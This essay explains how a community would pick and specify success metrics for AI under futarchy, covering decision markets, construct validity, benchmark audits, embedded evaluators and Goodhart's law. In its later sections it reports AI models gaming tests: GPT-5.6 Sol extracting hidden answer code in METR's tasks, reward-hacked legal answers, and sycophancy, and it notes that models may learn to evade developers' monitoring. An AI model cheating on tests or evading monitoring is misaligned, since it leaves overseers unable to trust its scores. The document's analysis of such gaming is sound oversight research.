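# Choosing a success metric for AI development, and how the choice steers decisions in a futarchy

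## What a success metric is and how a futarchy uses one

A success metric is a number, produced by a stated procedure, that a group officially uses to judge whether it has succeeded. Companies use profit, schools use exam results, and governments use gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a given period) in much of economic policy. Communities and governing bodies that want to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by results also need such numbers. They can measure how often an AI system answers correctly, how much its users like it, or how reliably it follows safety rules, but a change that improves one of these figures can worsen another.

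In a futarchy, people vote on a success metric, and the group adopts the policies that traders in betting markets expect to raise it. Members do not vote on the policies themselves. Unlike most groups, they have very little room to overrule the metric, so a mistake in it affects every later decision.

### Goals and proxies

A goal is what the community cares about, such as an assistant that helps people without harming them. Nobody can observe that directly, so people measure a proxy in its place. One proxy is the share of answers that users rate as good. A proxy becomes a success metric when the community officially decides to judge the assistant by it and writes down how to measure it. If an engineer privately tracks the number of complaints to gauge quality, that number is a proxy but not yet a success metric.

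Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, pairs goals with their usual proxies: patient health with patient numbers and profit, knowledge and skills with standardised test scores, and true and relevant research with publication counts. He argues that people use proxies because making a decision requires ranking the options on a single scale. The ranking must also be ready in time and affordable to produce. Journal editors would like to know whether other laboratories can repeat a result before they accept a paper, but that information does not exist yet, so it cannot enter the publication record that universities use in hiring. Some gap between proxy and goal therefore exists before anyone tries to exploit it. Goodhart's law refers to the further damage that occurs once rewards depend on a measure.

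Braganza also advises a group to state its goal even when it cannot define the goal precisely, because without a stated goal nobody can say that the proxy has gone wrong. A community that writes down only "satisfaction of 90" has no standard by which 90 could be a bad result.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A community governs an AI assistant and can adopt one of three proposals: P would train the assistant on user ratings, Q would make it refuse more requests, and R would give it better factual data. The community has three candidate metrics. Accuracy is the share of test questions the assistant gets right under a stated scoring rule. User satisfaction is how much users approve of the assistant, measured here on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety compliance rate is the percentage of tested cases in which the assistant follows a stated safety rule. Everyone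 accepts the same forecasts.

| Invented forecasts | Accuracy | User satisfaction | Safety compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as it is now | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| P: train on user ratings | 80 | **90** | 95 |
| Q: stricter refusals | 81 | 76 | **99.5** |
| R: better factual data | **86** | 82 | 96 |

If the metric is accuracy, R beats Q by five points. If it is satisfaction, P beats R by eight points, and if it is safety compliance, Q beats R by 3.5 points. The members agree on the facts, so the decision depends entirely on which metric they have made official. R is the only proposal that lowers none of the three figures, but it loses under two of the metrics because a decision based on one metric ignores the effects on the other two.

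### Why Hanson separates values from beliefs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed futarchy in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), and a revised version appeared in a journal in 2013. In arguing for it, he assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not gather the information their citizens hold, that speculative markets are the best general institution for gathering it, and that people can tell after the fact whether a nation has become rich and happy or poor and miserable.

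In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy now aggregates both values and information, and that he would change only how it aggregates information. A voter has little reason to study what import quotas do to an economy, since one vote almost never decides anything, but a trader who is wrong about them loses money. This encourages people who know more to trade and others to stay out, so prices come to reflect the better-informed opinions.

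Hanson cites comparisons in which betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to the result of US presidential elections 451 times out of 596, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales six times out of eight. Election results and sales figures are known soon and leave little to dispute. National welfare over several decades is harder to bet on, and Hanson, who considers speculative markets generally accurate, names long-term movements in aggregate prices as a possible exception.

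Voters keep control of values because a bet can be settled only by an official judgement about a matter of fact. An exchange can pay out on whether GDP rose, but not on whether a nation ought to have preferred leisure to GDP. Hanson uses monetary policy as one example of where values and factual questions separate most naturally. Specialists differ somewhat over how much weight to give inflation, unemployment and growth, but they mostly disagree about which interest rate would bring the results they all want. The scheme is not tied to any ideology. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson writes that it could lead to extreme socialism or to a minimal state, depending on what voters ask for and what speculators think would deliver it.

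### What GDP+ contains

Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement. Hanson calls the measure GDP+ and leaves its content to them, though he sketches several versions. The simplest is an average of the square root of GDP in each future period, with later periods discounted at a few per cent a year. The square root makes each additional unit of output count for less than the one before. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year about 23 years away counts half as much as the present one.

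A fuller version divides GDP among subgroups of the population, for example by region, age or income, and adds up the square roots of the amounts. A more equal split of the same total then scores higher. If two groups had 100 units each, the score would be 10 + 10 = 20, but if they had 196 and 4 units, it would be 14 + 2 = 16. More complex versions could include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, cultural prowess and happiness, and could give some weight to foreigners and animals. Hanson expects that some of the hardest choices will be about how to count people who are born, arrive or leave.

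He thinks a quantity that is hard to measure can still go into the formula. In his view, speculators are nearly indifferent to risk and do no hidden work that a noisy measure could distort, unlike a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, who may neglect whatever the tests miss. If people care about the beauty of their city centres, several independent commissions can rank the centres, and the formula can include the median ranking.

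A bet on a sum over the indefinite future could never be settled, because the sum is never complete. Every bet needs a settlement, which is the official reading of the metric that decides what each share pays, and a horizon, which is the time between the decision and that reading. Hanson suggests counting annual welfare for the next twenty years, then adding a weighted term for total welfare as officials at the end of that period define it.

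### How a policy becomes law

The machinery is a decision market: a set of betting markets, one for each option, whose prices determine which option the government takes. For a proposed policy, one market estimates GDP+ on the condition that the policy passes and another estimates it on the condition that the policy does not. Writing W for welfare and E[W | …] for its expected value under a condition, the rule is that a proposal becomes law when the markets clearly show

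E[W | adopted] > E[W | not adopted].

Because prices fluctuate, a futarchy needs a rule for when a price difference is clear enough to approve a policy. Under one set of conservative rules that Hanson offers, the difference would have to be at least twice the bid-ask spreads (the gaps between the best offers to buy and to sell), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Anyone could propose a policy for a fee of $100,000 and would be paid back ten times the fee if the policy passed.

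Hanson adds several protections for the metric. Markets may not approve a policy that substantially changes how officials measure welfare, since traders would otherwise support it just because it raised the measurement. Courts may strike down a welfare definition that builds in a particular policy, for example by including a large bonus for building one specified road. The definition may also contain what Hanson calls a bug, an unintended consequence of oversimplifying what people value. A further market therefore estimates the policy's effect on welfare as the representatives will define it after some delay, perhaps a year. If that market clearly shows a loss, the policy is vetoed.

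### One trade, step by step

Suppose the invented community adopts this system and votes for accuracy. Its exchange lists conditional shares, which are bets on the metric's future value that apply only if the community takes a particular option. A share in R pays one cent per point of accuracy if the community adopts R. Otherwise, the exchange cancels the trade and refunds the buyer.

A trader who believes the forecast of 86 buys a share in R for $0.84. If the community adopts R and the official test later gives 86, the share pays $0.86 and she gains $0.02, which the seller loses. If the test gives 82, she loses $0.02. If the community adopts P or Q instead, she gets her $0.84 back.

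The refund makes the price informative about R alone. Let *a* be the chance that the community adopts R, *m* the payout she expects in the cases where it does, and *p* the price. Her expected gain is

*a* × (*m* − *p*) + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *a* × (*m* − *p*).

As long as *a* is above zero, she should buy whenever *m* exceeds *p*, however unlikely adoption is. But a small *a* shrinks the reward, and Hanson concedes that trading costs may discourage people from betting on proposals that seem unlikely to be adopted. If traders do take part, they buy shares in R at 0.84 and 0.85 until the price nears 0.86. Shares in Q should settle near 0.81, and shares in P and in leaving the assistant alone near 0.80. Hanson's rule compares each proposal with the status quo. Because there are three rival proposals, the community also needs a rule that the highest price wins, so it adopts R.

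The exchange itself takes no risk. Hanson describes a bank that takes in a dollar and issues two assets whose payouts always add up to a dollar. Here, one asset would pay accuracy divided by 100, in dollars, and the other would pay the rest. If accuracy were 86, they would pay $0.86 and $0.14.

If the community had voted for satisfaction, the same traders with the same beliefs would have priced P at 0.90, R at 0.82 and Q at 0.76, and P would have won. A trader who thought that P would make the assistant worse for its users would still have bought shares in P at 0.88, because the shares pay according to the ratings. Hanson acknowledges that speculators would favour whatever raises measured welfare, including policies that only widen the gap between measured and real welfare. He answers that businesses face the same difficulty when they set incentives for managers and sales staff, and often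 manage to limit it.

### Cowen's objection

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) that he expected futarchy to succeed only on a very partial basis. He explained, "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." He added that democracy also has an expressive function and maintains public morale and cohesion, however well or badly it finds the best policy.

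Cowen did not develop the objection, but the invented community shows that it has substance. A member who votes for satisfaction may value users' approval for its own sake. More probably, she thinks that users who approve of an answer have received good help, which is a belief about the world and may be false. Her vote builds that belief into the metric, and the market does not test it, because the shares settle on the ratings and no trader can earn anything by showing that the belief is false. A member can also use the vote on values to choose a policy. If she has seen the table and wants stricter refusals, she can vote for Q by voting for safety compliance.

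Welfare economics has long distinguished what counts as social welfare from what anyone knows about the effects of policies, but professional practice suggests that mixing the two is normal. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that researchers justify their welfare functions partly by conjecture about what society values and partly by mathematical convenience. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises the possibility that a handful of people may set the values built into a particular market, even if the members approve that market in a routine vote.

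Hanson replied to Cowen on his own blog, Overcoming Bias. He agreed that the non-policy functions of government matter, said that he had never called the separation easy, and proposed trying decision markets on a small scale first. He thereby conceded most of what Cowen had claimed. He made a stronger argument in another post there, against the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, who preferred to have evaluators judge after the fact whether a policy had done good. Abramowicz worried that legislators would write a poor formula for GDP+. Hanson answered that case-by-case judgements also contain errors about value. He compared them to scattered data points: the larger the errors in the points, the simpler the curve one should draw through them. An explicit and fairly crude metric may therefore be closer to what people value than their verdicts on individual cases are.

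This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that leaving values unstated keeps them safe. It works when members' errors point in different directions, but not when most members share an error, and the belief that satisfied users are well-served users could easily be one. Hanson further argues in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, also on Overcoming Bias, that consistent choices require a single scale in any case, and that every political system has some measure of who wins, currently votes. Both points are fair, but consistency does not ensure that a community has chosen the right metric.

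The veto comes closer to answering the objection because it lets traders bet on faults they expect the community to find in the metric. Suppose the community has voted for satisfaction, and traders expect it to regret this and switch to safety compliance within a year. P would raise satisfaction from 80 to 90 but lower compliance from 96 to 95, so the veto market would show a loss and, if the gap were clear enough, block P. This protection depends on members finding their mistake within the year, so P would go through if they needed three years.

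## Turning a goal into a measurable quantity

A community can look for faults in a metric before it votes. Psychologists, educators and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology, and they have developed ways to test construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for.

### How to test a measure

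*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought these tests to computer science. One of its examples comes from US healthcare, where prediction models help to choose patients for programmes that give extra support to people with complex health problems. The programmes aim to reach those who need the most care, and many of the models use the expected cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But less is spent on someone who has trouble getting care than on an equally ill person who gets it easily, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still pick the wrong patients. Only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

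Content validity means that a measure covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. Costs fail this test as a measure of the need for care because they reflect access to care as well as illness. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. Such agreement was missing when a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave a low score to Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents had given her excellent reviews. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not closely follow a largely unrelated concept. Predictive validity is the ability to predict things that should be related to the concept but were not used to calculate the measure. For example, a measure of the need for care should predict patients' health.

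Agreement between measures is weak evidence of validity if they share a fault. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with other arrest-based scores, yet all would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat validity as a matter of degree that people must support with several kinds of evidence. They also ask whether the results look plausible and support what researchers already know about the concept, and what happens when people use them.

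As the invented community's accuracy metric, a general-knowledge quiz would have poor content validity if members mostly ask the assistant about tax forms. To test convergent validity, the community could have experts grade a few hundred real conversations and check whether the grades rank versions of the assistant in the same order as the quiz scores. To test predictive validity, it could check whether members repeat questions less often after using a version that scores well.

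A measure can also be unreliable, which means that it gives different results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a teacher-rating model in one year and 96 in the next. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, unreliability comes from random error, while poor validity comes from systematic error, or bias. A measured value *x* can be written as

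*x* = *g* + *b* + *e*,

where *g* is the true value, *b* the bias and *e* a random error that averages zero. A longer test shrinks *e* but leaves *b* as it was.

This matters for a decision market because traders price the average payout they expect, which is *g* + *b*. Random error and bias that is the same for every proposal have little effect on which proposal wins. The market chooses the worse of two proposals when the bias favours it by more than the real difference between them. A community should therefore worry most about errors that help one proposal more than another.

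### From an idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels in going from an idea to a number, using the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept is everything people might mean by that phrase. The systematized concept is an explicit definition in terms of things people can observe. It might name three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal. The measurement instruments are the tools, such as instructions for the people who read the text and count the patterns. The measurements are the counts.

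They complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments, without writing an explicit definition in between. People who cannot read the code then have no opportunity to object. With an explicit definition, a disabled person can point out that it omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", without knowing how the software works. This makes the definition the natural thing for members of a futarchy to debate and vote on.

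Someone must still make a value judgement about whether linguists, members of the groups or cheap online workers will count the patterns, and these readers may disagree about what they see. Jacobs and Wallach warn that settling a dispute about values inside a formula makes it harder for the people most affected to take part. A community that votes on the definition and leaves the rest to technicians should at least require them to publish their choices. It should also repeat the validity tests when it borrows a measure, since one that works for one population or purpose may fail for another.

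### What researchers found when they checked AI benchmarks

Most ready-made measures a community could borrow are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to cut these to 522, and then 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each.

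About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12 per cent took their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain. Such data can have hidden limits. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

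These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also relies on what the benchmarks' designers reported, so it does not show that the scores are wrong.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that could not separate the models or gave inconsistent results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, usually produced similar rankings, but benchmarks with the same safety label often did not. Many of the correlations were close to zero or negative for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content.

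A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

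"Safety" may cover several qualities that need not rise together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They did not control for general ability, which can make scores on unrelated tests correlate. Even if the benchmarks are well made, a community that votes for "safety" and lets someone else pick the benchmark has not yet decided which qualities it wants.

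### What a complete metric states

A metric's definition leaves no such gap only if it specifies the concept, the cases, the scoring rule, the aggregation (how the individual scores become one number), the test conditions, the time horizon and who does the measuring. A full specification of accuracy for the invented community might read as follows.

| Part | Invented specification |
|---|---|
| Concept | Correct answers to members' factual questions. Advice, opinions and creative writing do not count. |
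| Cases | 2,000 questions, which the auditor draws at random from all the factual questions that members asked in the month before the test. |
| Scoring rule | One point if the answer agrees with a reference answer that experts have written. No points if it is wrong or partly wrong, if the assistant refuses, or if it got hold of the reference answer. |
| Aggregation | Total points divided by 2,000 and multiplied by 100. Every question has the same weight. |
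| Test conditions | The version that members use on the day of the test, with the same instructions, search tools and memory. One attempt per question. |
| Horizon | Twelve months after the community adopts a proposal. |
| Who measures | An outside auditor whom the community pays and who may not trade in the markets. Two people grade each answer, and a third settles disagreements. |

The number of questions determines how far chance can move the score. If the assistant's true accuracy is *p* and the auditor asks *n* questions, the result will fall within about

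1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of *p* in 95 per cent of tests. For a true accuracy of 86 per cent, the margin is 1.5 points with 2,000 questions and 6.8 points with 100. With the shorter test, the community could adopt R, get the full improvement from 80 to 86, and see no rise at all.

The clause on refusals can change the decision. Suppose that out of every 100 questions, the assistant under Q would refuse 10, answer 81 correctly and get 9 wrong. Under R it would refuse 2, answer 86 correctly and get 12 wrong. If refused questions count towards the total, R wins by 86 per cent to 81. If the auditor leaves them out, Q wins, because it scores 81/90, or 90 per cent, while R scores 86/98, or about 88 per cent. Members who voted for "accuracy" may have had either rule in mind.

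### Scores that depended on one clause

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, faced a similar choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

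Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
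| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success made Sol's estimated time horizon more than twenty times as high. A conditional share that paid one cent per hour of time horizon would have paid 11 cents, 71 cents or over $2.70, depending on how cheating was scored.

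None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data from several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had stated its rule and published the alternatives. A community that wrote only "time horizon" into its metric would have had to choose among the three treatments after the test, when everyone knew who would gain from each.

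For ARC-AGI-3, the disputed clause concerned the test conditions. The benchmark uses unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

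The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already argued for features like the adapter's in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The older harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI pointed out that its own products do not discard reasoning this way.

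OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its argument is sound if the question is what users will get. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers, because every model then plays under the same conditions. It now reports both results and labels them, but others can still mix them up. In TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), the outlet admits that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for Sol, which came from the Standard harness. The invented community wants to know how well its members are served, so it specifies that the assistant be tested with the settings they use. If it were choosing between assistants from several companies, it would have reason to add a test under common conditions.

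### Who measures

Developers know their systems best and also have the most to gain or lose from the score. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), the scale came from the research group Epoch AI, and Claude had reached AL4 in 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above. The 26 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on where a rater draws the line between close direction and supervision.

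Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, for its index. Outsiders could not have produced the index without those records. But Anthropic noted in its post on the index that it had used its own models for the ratings. Repeating the ratings would reveal random error, but not any tendency by Claude to overestimate its share of a task. Anthropic might benefit from a high figure, which advertises Claude, or from a low one, which reassures regulators, so outsiders cannot easily guess the direction of any error. The most useful check would be for independent people to rate the tasks in a random sample of the same records.

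An outside evaluator is not always independent. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Customers can also sign away the right to test. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that almost bought an AI product under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it, but had the clause removed at the last minute.

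Outside evaluation is also limited by its timing, because evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally, and reveals little about the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It would profit from such work and has since received some, but METR reached a similar view in its post on Sol, which says that a test before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring.

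Companies have begun to admit such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team's six members have desks and company equipment but cannot see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can demand cuts only within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive.

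Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. The middle tier may publish without approval, while the lowest, which includes the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level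 access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI instead gives evaluators the resources each assessment needs, which leaves the company with more say over what they see.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that they cannot examine everything, but six people with access to the records could check one published number, the automation index. Anthropic has said that it wants outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

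### Whether scores should govern at all

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that better specifications and better auditors would not solve the problem, because the tests used to oversee AI come from the same industry, and the same competitive pressures, as the systems under test. Developers learn what evaluators look for, and models come to do well on evaluations without becoming safer or more useful. An AI model, they say, adapts directly and without reluctance, whereas a school that teaches to the test needs teachers to work out how, and some of them will resist. They prefer oversight based on learning and inquiry to certifying systems by their scores.

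Their description of the mechanism is overstated. Running a benchmark does not by itself change a model. A developer has to train on the results, or on similar tasks, before the model can adapt to them. An auditor can make this harder by drawing new questions for each test. But Sol's behavior in METR's tasks supports part of their case. It exploited flaws in the test while taking it, and new questions would not have prevented that.

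Benchmarks also have advantages that an inquiry lacks. Ho and colleagues criticise benchmarks at length but grant that they give standardised, reproducible results at scale and across models, teams and time. Their remedy includes pilot projects, randomised trials and continued measurement after a system goes into use. These also produce numbers, but from people using the system for its real purpose.

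A futarchy's markets need a number to pay out on, so an open-ended inquiry cannot replace the number, but it can produce one. The invented community could have several independent panels examine the assistant for a month, interview its users and give it a mark out of 100, and then use the median mark, much as Hanson would measure the beauty of city centres. Panels would be slower and more expensive than a benchmark, and traders would have to guess what the panellists will think, but it would be harder to prepare a model for them. If the community uses a benchmark instead, it can require the auditor to publish the individual answers along with the score. Readers can dispute how METR treated cheating because METR showed the result each treatment would have produced. A verdict that Sol was "acceptable" would have hidden those results.

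## Why a measure drifts from its goal once decisions depend on it

A metric can pass every validity test when a community adopts it and still drift from its goal later, because people start to choose and reward things for their scores. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in British monetary policy. In 1975 he wrote that a pattern people have found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it as a means of control. The social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote both statements and note that people have since applied them to much more than either man described.

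The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and say that Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because some measures stay useful long after they become targets, while others fail almost at once, depending on where their errors come from.

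### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so accepts whatever scores above a threshold on the metric. They distinguish four ways this selection can break the relationship between the metric and the goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score usually reflects both real quality and a lucky error. If a developer trains a hundred versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best benchmark score, that version is probably good, but its score probably overstates how good it is. This happens even if nobody cheats and the benchmark works as well as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

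Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the link between the score and the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not its answers were right. Extra length does little harm if the verdict at the end still fits. But the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the responses grew to that limit.

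After training, the model answered 10.9 per cent of 320 test questions in the required form, down from 90 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent. When it did answer in that form, in roughly 35 cases, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before training, so it may not have lost any legal ability. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

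Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric, or something else connected with it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching them anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which a new prompt raised a model's score for the reasons it gives ("rationale alignment") from 23.1 to 80 per cent. The score rose because the model imitated vocabulary, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

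In adversarial Goodhart, a second party has aims of its own. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a better documented case.

The second party can also benefit without altering the score. Suppose a data supplier knows which kinds of proposal the accuracy test overrates, and attaches its paid service to those. Those proposals win too often, so the community buys the service too often. The supplier has falsified nothing, and an audit of the test would find no misconduct by the supplier.

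### The best of 100 proposals

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Let the metric be

*M* = *G* + *b*,

where *G* is a proposal's value for the goal and *b* is the bias in its score. Traders can foresee the bias, so it enters the price. Assume that across proposals *G* and *b* are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

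Since *G* and *b* have the same distribution, neither should account for more of a given score than the other. Their expected values must therefore be equal, and they must add up to *M*, so

E[*G* | *M*] = *M*/2.

If the variances differ, the expected value is *M* × Var(*G*)/(Var(*G*) + Var(*b*)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general form of this formula.

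Suppose the community now chooses the highest-scoring of 100 proposals. The variance of *M* is 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore averages about 3.5 on the metric but only about 1.8 on the goal.

The gap between the chosen proposal's score and what it delivers grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.1 with 10 proposals to 2.7 with 10,000. The metric is still useful, though. A random choice among the 100 proposals would deliver 0 on average, and choosing by *G* directly would deliver 2.5, so choosing by the metric achieves about 70 per cent of the possible gain.

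*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score. Community members can apply this discount themselves by halving the market price. The price itself stays near 3.5 because the shares pay out on *M*. As long as the metric is equally accurate for all proposals, the discount does not change which proposal looks best.

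The ranking of proposals can change if the metric is less accurate for some than for others. Suppose one proposal scores 3 but belongs to a type whose bias has a variance of 3. Its expected value for the goal is 3 × 1/4, or 0.75. Another scores 2 and belongs to a type whose bias has a variance of 1, so its expected value is 1. The market picks the first proposal because it scores higher, even though the second is better for the goal in expectation. Under a satisfaction metric, training on user ratings could easily belong to the less accurate type, because models tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

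### When a few errors are enormous

These results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors hardly ever occur. A proposal could score 10 with 5 points of quality and 5 of bias, or with 0 of quality and 10 of bias. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, so high scores remain good evidence of quality.

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal fortunes, than in a bell curve. Suppose the chance that the bias exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, while quality still follows the bell curve. One proposal in 100 has a bias above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. Almost every proposal that scores far above 10 is therefore an ordinary one with a huge bias. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals would typically score about 12, but its quality would average about 0.3, hardly better than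 that of a proposal chosen at random.

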